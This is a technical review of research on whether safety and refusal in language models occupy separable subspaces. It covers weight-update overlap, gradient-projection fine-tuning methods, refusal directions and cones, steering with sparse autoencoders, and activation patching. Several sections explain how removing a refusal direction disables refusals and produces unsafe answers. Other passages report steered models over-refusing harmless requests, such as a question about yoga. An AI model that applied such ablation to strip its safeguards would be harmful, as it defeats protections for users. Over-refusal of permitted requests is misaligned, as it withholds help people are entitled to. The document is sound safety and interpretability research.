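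The results from the purer safety update are less convincing than they seem, because the fine-tuning behind it didn't make the models very safe. It lowered the harm score from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama-3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2 7B, whereas Meta's own aligned version of Llama-2 7B scores 1.74. A subspace derived from such a weak change may miss most of what refusal depends on. The models also scored only 2.4% and 3.2% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, which leaves little room to detect a loss of mathematical ability.

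### How much different updates overlap

The leading alignment directions might be the wrong place to look. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared updates with each other. From each of two updates they took the smallest number of leading output directions that captured a chosen share of its energy. Call these numbers $k_1$ and $k_2$, and put the directions in the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. The mode subspace overlap (MSO) is

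$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

Each entry of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ is the cosine between a direction from one update and a direction from the other. The MSO is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other.

Chance alone produces some overlap. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has, on average, a share $k_2/d$ of its squared length inside a given $k_2$-dimensional subspace. Adding this up over $k_1$ vectors gives $k_1k_2/d$, and dividing by the smaller of the two numbers leaves

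$$\frac{\max(k_1, k_2)}{d}.$$

For subspaces of ranks 100 and 200 in 4,096 dimensions, the MSO expected by chance is about 0.05. It can be much higher in low dimensions. For two planes in three dimensions, for example, it is $2/3$. The floor and a wall of a room share one line, and their MSO is 0.5, which is the lowest that two planes in three dimensions can have.

If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, because they change the same behaviour in opposite directions. Their opposite signs don't affect the overlap, since a direction and its negative span the same line. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any of the five models. In the layers the study highlights, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. For the models with the purer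 safety update, the closest pair was mathematics and safety.

Part of the overlap between the mathematics and harm updates may come from their shared training setup rather than their data. Both start from the same aligned weights and use the same optimiser and learning rate, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from the developer's own pipeline. A shared setup can't explain the overlap between mathematics and the purer safety update, because those two start from different weights. The overlap expected by chance also differs for each pair. It would be 0.20 instead of 0.05 for a pair with ranks 100 and 800, so a fair ranking of the pairs must account for it.

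There is a more basic limit. Both the projections and the MSO use only an update's output directions, and say nothing about which inputs it responds to. Compare the toy update from the opening section, on the left, with a second one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both write to the output direction $(1, 0)$, so their MSO is 1. But the first responds only to the activation for harmful requests, $(3, 4)$, and the second only to the activation for arithmetic, $(4, -3)$. In Jain and colleagues' toy model, the change from safety training responded specifically to harmful inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues' tests in weight space would miss that kind of specificity.

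### Overlap in activations

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured activations in three models: the aligned model, a copy fine-tuned on mathematics, and a copy fine-tuned on the contaminated mixture. They gave each model 5,000 prompts from each of three sets: competition mathematics, harmful requests from BeaverTails, and ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, many of them toxic. At each layer they recorded the state at the last generated token, stacked the states for each set into a matrix, and computed the MSO between the sets.

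The main directions of activation aren't specific to harm, since those for mathematics problems and harmful prompts overlapped more than chance predicts. In some models, they overlapped more than the directions for the two sets of harmful prompts did with each other. The results were similar when the researchers used earlier tokens or replaced the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals.

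A safety direction could still exist, because two groups can vary along the same main directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose the activations of both groups spread widely along a horizontal axis, with harmful prompts one unit above it and harmless prompts one unit below. Their main directions overlap perfectly because both are horizontal, but the vertical coordinate separates the groups without error. ToxiGen's statements also differ in form from BeaverTails' requests, which would reduce the overlap between the harmful sets regardless of how the model represents harm.

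Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing a direction in the activations can control refusal in a given model. They reject the stronger claim that one stable, low-dimensional subspace encodes only safety, so that a developer could edit it without affecting useful skills. The first version of their paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The final title adds "Linearly" because the experiments don't test nonlinear structures.

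### Removing one gradient from another

Several methods that treat safety as partly separable modify gradients during training. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient of a loss. If a step that improves safety would also raise the loss on capability, the method removes the part that would raise that loss, as the gradient projection in SAVeR² does.

Here is one such step for a model with two weights. The capability loss has the gradient $(3, 4)$, the safety loss has the gradient $(5, -10)$, and the step size is 0.01. An ordinary safety step moves the weights by $(-0.05, 0.10)$. To a first approximation, a loss changes by the dot product of its gradient with the step:

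$$\text{safety: } 5(-0.05) - 10(0.10) = -1.25, \qquad \text{capability: } 3(-0.05) + 4(0.10) = +0.25.$$

The model gets safer and loses some capability. To prevent this, take the capability gradient at length one, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is $0.6 \cdot 5 - 0.8 \cdot 10 = -5$. Subtracting that component gives

$$(5, -10) - (-5)(0.6, 0.8) = (8, -6),$$

which is at right angles to $(3, 4)$. The new step is $(-0.08, 0.06)$. It leaves the capability loss where it was and lowers the safety loss by 1.00, so the model keeps 80% of the safety gain. Had the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would have remained.

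*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation in a method called OGPSA. The method estimates capability gradients from two small sets of examples, one about helpfulness and one about truthfulness, and removes the directions of both gradients from each safety gradient. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 10,000 safety examples. The table compares it with plain SFT followed by DPO. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety on harmful prompts, and IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions. Higher scores are better in every column.

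| Model | Version | StrongReject | WildChat | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before safety training | 56.6 | 15.8 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| | Plain SFT and DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| | With OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 70.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| | Plain SFT and DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| | With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

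For Qwen, OGPSA recovered nearly all of the lost instruction-following ability and kept most of the safety, although MMLU fell slightly further. For Llama, it recovered more than half of the IFEval loss but lost 5 points on StrongReject and 14 on WildChat. Weaker safety training could also reduce safety while preserving more instruction-following ability. For example, averaging the plainly trained Llama's weights with the original ones gives 83.3 on StrongReject and 62.1 on IFEval. If scores changed linearly between the averaged model and the plainly trained one, a model that matched OGPSA on StrongReject would score about 49 on IFEval. OGPSA scored 57.7, so the projection seems to do more than weaken the training.

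The headline result is harder to trust because it depends mostly on one test. The study's "average gain" is the mean percentage change on ten tests, and OGPSA raised it from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. One of the ten is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which both models score below 4%. Plain training lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 0.53%, while OGPSA left it at 3.03%. Because the average uses relative changes, this 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement for Qwen. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement.

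The ablations show that the directions OGPSA removes depend on the data used to estimate them and change during training, so they aren't a fixed capability subspace. A single gradient from truthfulness data raised Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO from 1.57% to 3.17% but lowered its IFEval score, while a single gradient from helpfulness data improved helpfulness but did little for SimpleQA. Sun and colleagues normally re-estimate the directions every 5 steps during DPO. When they estimated them only once, the StrongReject score fell from 72.6 to 65.1 and SimpleQA from 3.35% to 1.50%, close to the results of plain DPO.

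The method's success also doesn't show that safety and capability are separate. A random direction in a space of 7 billion weights would have less than a billionth of its squared length in a two-dimensional subspace, so removing that part would have no noticeable effect. If removing two directions makes a difference, the safety gradient must overlap with them far more than chance predicts. The method helps because safety and capability interfere at each training step, and the model can still learn safety because most of the safety gradient lies outside those two directions.

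### Protecting safety from later training

Developers can also use the same calculation to preserve safety when they fine-tune a safe model for a new task. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which removes from each task gradient the components that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace. They report that a model trained this way performs as well on the task as one fine-tuned normally and recovers nearly all of its original safety, even when the fine-tuning data are adversarial.

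SPF rests on three observations: safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace while task gradients spread over many more dimensions, the two often point in opposing directions, and a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. The first and third may have more to do with refusals than with safety. Models word their refusals in much the same way, so refusal examples will tend to have similar gradients. Comparing them with gradients from another stock reply, such as a standard greeting, would help test this.

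The second observation also appears in *NeuronGuard* (2026), which reports a negative dot product between task and safety gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. But two unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product half the time, so the size of the negative dot product matters more than how often it occurs. At each step, the *NeuronGuard* method corrects one of the two gradients, picked at random, so that it doesn't always favor the same goal. *SafeGrad* (2025) reports that methods that simply train on both goals at once are much less effective when a large share of the data is harmful, and attributes this to the same conflict between gradients.

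GuardSpace protects refusal during fine-tuning by restricting which inputs the weight update can act on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run a safe model on a few hundred harmful prompts and collect the activations entering each layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. They build a projector $P$ onto the directions orthogonal to these activations. An ordinary LoRA update is a product of two small matrices, $BA$, and GuardSpace uses $BAP$ instead. Because $PX = 0$, the update adds nothing to the layer's output on those prompts, however $A$ and $B$ change in training.

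Suppose, as in the gradient example, that harmful prompts produce the activation $(3, 4)$, arithmetic produces $(4, -3)$, and one row of the update is $(5, -10)$. The row's output is −25 for the harmful prompt and 50 for arithmetic. The projector changes the row to $(8, -6)$, whose output is 0 for the harmful prompt and still 50 for arithmetic.

GuardSpace also starts the adapter from parts of the original weights that matter little on harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, then the percentage accuracy on GSM8K, after fine-tuning on GSM8K data with 10% unsafe examples.

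| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 3.2 / 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

These are large improvements in safety with almost no loss of accuracy. When the data contained no unsafe examples, there was less room for improvement, with 8.8% of Llama-2's answers harmful after plain LoRA and 2.8% after GuardSpace. The projector accounts for most of GuardSpace's effect. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 52.0% of prompts when trained with GuardSpace minus the projector, compared with 5.2% when trained with the projector and an ordinary LoRA initialization.

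The theory is exact only if some directions are completely unused. But 520 prompts of eight tokens each would give 4,160 activation vectors, enough to span all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2's residual stream. In practice, the projector presumably treats directions used less than some cut-off as unused, so the protection depends on that cut-off.

It is also unclear how much the projector's effect depends on harmful content in the prompts used to build it. The projector in the main results was built from RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentence openings and contains few requests that a model would refuse. Projectors built from AdvBench, OR-Bench and a mixture of all three datasets worked about as well. Harmful prompts are mostly ordinary English, so a projector that blocks the update's effect on them may also block its effect on most text that doesn't look like a mathematics problem. That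 would preserve refusal along with nearly everything else the model already did. Testing a projector built from harmless prompts about cooking or travel would show whether the harmful content matters.

### Starting from safety features

The remaining method, by Wang and colleagues, starts LoRA from the sparse autoencoder features that separate safe from unsafe responses. The features' directions become the starting values of LoRA's output matrix $B$, which safety training can then change freely. In its main version, the method projects nothing away.

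Their theory predicts that this should work better than searching the raw activations. If safety involves $r$ independent directions, the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activation can recover only one of them, which leaves an error of $\sqrt{r-1}$ however much data one collects. This is true, but the limit comes from using a single vector, which can't span several dimensions in any setting. A method that took several directions from the raw activations wouldn't have this limit.

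The practical results are good. The table shows the share of safe answers on held-out prompts and the average accuracy on four tests of reasoning and reading.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | LoRA from safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 89.2% / 0.321 | 87.6% / 0.362 | 96.8% / 0.366 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.2% / 0.313 | 92.4% / 0.350 | 99.6% / 0.404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% / 0.339 | 92.0% / 0.652 | 99.2% / 0.670 |

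Safety rose by 7 to 9 points over plain LoRA, and capability rose slightly. Plain LoRA starts from values unrelated to safety, so measuring how much the safety content contributes would require a comparison with a version that starts from features about another topic.

Wang and colleagues also penalized activations outside the subspace, which should improve safety if safety lies within it. In Gemma-2-2B, the penalty raised the share of safe answers from 87.6% to 90.4% for plain LoRA, but lowered it from 96.8% to 95.2% for LoRA that started from the safety features. They also note that training shifts the subspace. The features seem to be a good starting point for safety training, but training from that point worked better without the penalty.

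### Whether the two sides conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing finished updates with single gradients. In Ponkshe and colleagues' first experiment, the finished update from mathematics training is the sum of about 600 steps, whereas OGPSA and SPF compare gradients at one point in training. Two kinds of training can be at right angles at every step and still produce the same finished update. Suppose capability training moves the weights by $(1, 0)$ and then $(0, 1)$, while safety training moves them by $(0, 1)$ and then $(1, 0)$. Both finished updates are $(1, 1)$. Because the capability directions can change between steps, OGPSA has to keep re-estimating them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that an update that starts at right angles to the directions that matter for safety may not stay that way.

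It also matters whether a method filters updates by the outputs they produce, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, or by the inputs they respond to, as GuardSpace does. In GuardSpace's own comparison on Llama-2, SafeLoRA, which derives its projection from the alignment update, reduced harmful answers only from 56.0% to 36.0%, compared with 3.6% for GuardSpace. The comparison isn't clean, because GuardSpace also uses harmful prompts and SafeLoRA uses no data. Still, the result fits the idea that whatever separates safety from other tasks is easier to find among a layer's inputs than among its outputs.

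The findings really do conflict on whether safety has an isolated subspace. *LSSF* (2026) describes a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a subspace in five models and didn't find one. *LSSF* restores safety by adding the main components of a safety update back into a fine-tuned model, but this doesn't require isolation. A model may refuse again and keep its other skills simply because the added change is small. Showing isolation would require projecting a mathematics update into the proposed subspace and finding that it has no more effect there than in a random subspace of the same size. In all five of Ponkshe and colleagues' models, mathematics training had more effect in the alignment subspace than in a random one.

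## Measuring refusal as a direction in activations and the capability cost of steering it

Evidence that refusal can be separated from other abilities is stronger for activations than for weights. In many chat models, one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the model refuses. Removing this direction barely changes most test scores, but adding more of it can lower them a lot.

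### Computing the direction

The usual method is the difference in means. Researchers run a chat model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and token position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations $(5, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, and two harmless ones produce $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The averages are $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, and their difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful activations have projections of 6.2 and 6.6 onto this direction, and the harmless ones have projections of 1.2 and 1.6.

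This shows only that the two groups differ. To test whether the direction controls refusal, researchers add it to activations or remove it from them. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation $(2, 0)$ gives $(5, 4)$, the activation of a harmful request, so the model should refuse. Removing the direction turns both $(5, 4)$ and $(2, 0)$ into $(1.28, -0.96)$, so later layers cannot distinguish the two requests.

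### The single-direction result

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

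The direction did not account for every refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 79.9% without the model's default safety instructions in the prompt and 22.6% with them. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama-2 seems to be able to follow written safety instructions even without the direction.

The table shows how removal changed the scores of the largest model in each family, in percentage points.

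| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Switching off refusal consistently lowered only TruthfulQA scores, and TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse. If these models needed the refusal direction for school mathematics, GSM8K scores should have fallen consistently too, but they didn't. They didn't rise much either, so if safety training had reduced the models' mathematical ability, switching off refusal did not restore it.

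The researchers computed many candidate directions per model and picked one partly because removing it changed little else. They describe their result as an existence proof, so the table shows only that these models have a direction that can be removed with little loss of capability. Removing a typical candidate may do more damage, and some models may have no direction that can be removed so safely. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that removing the direction from Phi4-Mini lowered its score by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K. An intervention on fewer components and dimensions suppressed refusal with losses of no more than 2 points, so much of the damage came from removing things that refusal didn't depend on.

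### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of subtracting average activations (the difference-in-means method). They optimised each direction so that adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and answers to harmless requests stayed the same. In seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised direction. Some of the larger drop therefore came from a poor estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

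In the same search, Wollschläger and colleagues also found cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every combination of its basis directions with non-negative weights. If $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span a refusal cone, then $(0.6, 0.8)$ and every other direction between them also control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the directions worked poorly as the dimension rose, especially in small models.

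Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so five of them may not be five separate mechanisms. Suppose a layer copies the first coordinate of an activation into the second, so that $(3, 0)$ becomes $(3, 3)$. If we set the first coordinate to 0 before that layer, the second stays at 0 too. Something similar happened in Gemma 2 2B, where removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions whose removal leaves the others' strength unchanged at every layer. They found several that still affected refusal much more than random directions did, and removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

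I would not conclude from this that models ordinarily use several separate refusal mechanisms.

The researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced by removing the original difference-in-means direction. A search through thousands of dimensions may also find several ways to disrupt one mechanism.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the main refusal direction matters more than the others. In Qwen 3 8B, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing directions worked much less well when the main one was not among them. Adding the main direction caused refusals, but adding the second soon produced nonsense, and adding the fifth caused no refusals. The paper does not rule out an implementation error as the explanation. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also reproduced the single-direction effect, with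 removal cutting refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were mixed in with those for requests it answered, so the same direction does not explain over-refusal well.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect: the models refused both harmful and harmless requests. At the strength used for the main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of both, whichever direction the researchers added. Any two directions will seem to have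 the same effect when the model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones at lower strengths.

Removing the directions separated them better. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. In a pooled test, removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds of refusal reversed about 70% to 87% of refusals, while removing most of the single-kind directions reversed fewer than a quarter. Removing the safety direction reversed only 2% to 14%, far less than the 2024 result would suggest, so these figures must depend heavily on how a direction is estimated. Joad and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the overlap between directions. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features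 common to the different kinds of refusal, plus others tied to a style, such as a legal disclaimer or a terse "I don't understand".

### Harmfulness and refusal

In most of these comparisons, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so subtracting averages can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

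In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so an answered harmful request lay nearer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that follow the request, activations grouped by whether the model refused. They computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

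Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", although a direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer toward "Certainly".

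This is good evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harmfulness. It is weaker evidence that the model's assessment of the request stayed the same, because the direction may only promote words like "No". In an online discussion, one of the researchers said that the outputs are mixed when the prompt doesn't specify which words to answer with, and that the model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer.

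The harmfulness signal also persists under some jailbreaks. In Qwen2, a classifier based on that signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B they diverged most in late layers. The distinction matters for entanglement with general capability, because recognising harm could overlap heavily with ordinary skills even if refusing overlaps very little.

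### Adding refusal costs more than removing it

A developer would want to strengthen refusal rather than remove it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini by holding one refusal-related feature at a constant high value while the model ran. The table compares two steering strengths with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. The refusal rates were measured on WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

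| Version | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature, moderate | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature, strong | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Over-refusal can't explain the lower test scores, because the researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. The model was getting questions wrong, and on MMLU it had started choosing answer C disproportionately often.

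When holding a refusal feature high lowers a model's test scores, the damage seems to come from this way of steering rather than from anything particular to safety. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability, but when they held a feature for Western philosophy high as a control, the scores could fall even further.

Adding a direction can harm capability even when removing it does not, as the two-dimensional example shows. Suppose an arithmetic problem produces the activation $(4, -3)$. Its projection onto $(0.6, 0.8)$ is zero, so removing the refusal direction changes nothing. Adding $(3, 4)$ moves the activation to $(7, 1)$, which may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. Constant steering adds this vector at every token of every problem. A large capability loss from adding a direction is therefore weak evidence that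 arithmetic normally uses it.

A smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar losses, with MMLU falling from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. The over-refusal rate published for that check, 60.65% on XSTest, looks wrong because it is identical to the GSM8K score before rounding, and no whole number of XSTest's 250 safe prompts gives that percentage.

Later work has somewhat reduced the loss of capability from steering. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced a different kind of sparse autoencoder, which improved safety on HarmBench in Qwen and Gemma models with smaller MMLU losses than conventional sparse autoencoders. It also preserved more general ability than difference-in-means steering, though sometimes with slightly less safety. O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would leave arithmetic unaffected but make safety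 depend on the classifier.

### SafeSteer: training a student from a steered teacher

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses steering only during training. It adds the refusal direction to a copy of the model, the teacher, which then refuses every request, harmful or not. The student starts as the unmodified model, generates its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and is trained to bring some of its token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

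To avoid teaching the student to refuse everything, the researchers restrict the training to 50 "safety tokens". These are the tokens whose probability the steering raises most consistently, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". Write $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ for the probabilities that the student and the teacher give token $v$, and $S$ for the set of 50. At each position the loss is

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

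The table gives average attack success rates on seven safety benchmarks and average scores on five capability benchmarks. The averages were recalculated from the individual benchmark results because two of the published averages are slightly wrong.

| Model | Attack success | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.6% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.8 → 62.9 |
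| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The most impressive result is for Qwen2.5, whose attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 19.3% to 7.3% with no drop in its capability average. The Llama-3-8B result is nearly uninformative because the model hardly became safer. A competing method, BFPO, lowered Llama-3-8B's attack success rate to 2.5% with almost the same capability (63.0), but it used far more data.

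AlpacaEval was the only capability score that fell in all four models, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. It compares each model with Alpaca-7B, a weak model that these four beat more than 90% of the time, so it detects modest declines poorly. None of the twelve benchmarks measures over-refusal, an obvious risk when the teacher refuses everything.

Li, An and colleagues attribute the small loss of capability to training only on safety tokens. Training on the whole vocabulary lowered the average of the mathematics and coding scores by a further 0.4 to 3.9 points. But the restriction also makes the training gentler, because the loss as printed is lowest when the student gives the safety tokens less probability than the teacher does. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8, the term $p \log(p/0.8)$ reaches its minimum at $0.8/e$, or about 0.29, provided that tokens outside the set can take up the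 rest. Training on safety tokens alone doesn't guarantee that capability survives. When the researchers rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to one, Qwen2.5's attack success rate dropped to 0.21%, but its capability average fell by 3.0 points. Llama-3.2's average fell by 4.8 points with no gain in safety.

### Why overlapping points prove little

Li, An and colleagues also gave 300 general prompts to the original model, the teacher and the student. They recorded the last layer's state at the final prompt token and plotted the states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most. The teacher's points lay far from the original model's, while the student's overlapped them almost entirely. The researchers conclude that safety training left general capability untouched.

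The plot can't support that conclusion, because Llama-3-8B's states have 4,096 dimensions and a two-dimensional plot can hide changes in the rest. Suppose the original model's points are $(x, y, 0)$, the student's are $(x, y, 1)$ and the teacher's are $(x + 20, y, 0)$. If $x$ and $y$ vary widely, PCA will keep those two coordinates and drop the third. The student's points will then sit on top of the original ones, even though they have all moved. Including the teacher makes this worse, because its large shift stretches the plot's scale and helps determine which directions PCA keeps.

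Two clouds of points can also overlap even when individual prompts have moved. If training swaps the states of a history question and a coding question, the plot looks the same as before. The plot also covers only the final prompt token, before the model has written anything, so it may not reflect small changes that add up over the hundreds of tokens in a mathematics solution. The benchmark scores are much better evidence about capability than the plot.

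Separate clusters of activations can also mislead, because they may reflect only a difference in wording. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared three forms of prompt and could tell them apart using layer 1 activations, far earlier than the layers where activations predicted refusal well.

### What the refusal direction leaves out

The difference in means compares two kinds of request in the finished model, so it misses any change from safety training that affects both kinds equally. If training had moved all four activations in the opening example by $(10, 0)$, both averages would have moved by the same amount, and $r$ would still be $(3, 4)$. Such a shift could damage the model's arithmetic without changing the refusal direction.

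Part of the direction may also form before safety training. In exploratory experiments on OLMo, harmfulness directions from late pretraining checkpoints steered the final Instruct model modestly, while directions from any post-training checkpoint steered it much more effectively. Post-training seems to have strengthened or realigned a direction that already partly existed. It is unclear how much of that change came from the safety examples, as in any comparison with a base model.

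We can also control an output without fully knowing what produces it. Safety training could change thousands of weights that detect harm, alter tone or shorten reasoning, and removing one direction would still stop most refusals if they all depend on that direction.

A more direct test would be to remove the refusal direction from a reasoning model that lost accuracy in safety training, such as one of those that fell by 30 points after training on one-sentence refusals, and then measure its mathematics accuracy again. If its accuracy recovered, the refusal mechanism itself would be interfering with reasoning. If the model stopped refusing but still failed the same problems, the damage would have to come from something else the training changed.

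## Tracing refusal through layers and components

A refusal direction is a signal that controls refusal. Finding it doesn't show which layers, attention heads or MLPs write it into the residual stream, so researchers trace those parts with activation patching. They copy an internal state from one run of a model into another and measure how much the output changes.

### How activation patching works

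The toxicity experiments copied states from one model into another, but to trace refusal, researchers usually need only one model and two prompts: a harmful request that the model refuses and a harmless one that it answers. They run the model on both and save its internal states. Then they run the harmful request again, replacing the state at one chosen point, such as the output of a single attention head, with the state from the harmless run. The later layers work from the altered state, so any change in the output comes from that one replacement.

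Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measure the change with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let $L$ be the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus the logit of the likeliest compliance token. The normalised effect of a patch is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

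Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 8 and "Sure" a logit of 2 on the harmful request, so $L$ is 6, and $L$ is −4 on the harmless request. If copying one head's output lowers $L$ from 6 to 1, the effect is $(1-6)/(-4-6) = 0.5$, so the patch moves the model halfway from refusing to answering. If copying another head's output raises $L$ to 8, the effect is −0.2, which means that head was suppressing refusal on the harmful request.

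These patching effects don't have to add up to 1. If a refusal needs two heads to work together, patching either one stops it, so each head has an effect of 1. If either head is enough by itself, patching only one changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0 and both could wrongly appear not to matter.

A probe only tests whether a state contains some information, so it can't show whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. If no later part of the model uses a head's signal, patching that head has no effect, even if a probe can read the signal accurately.

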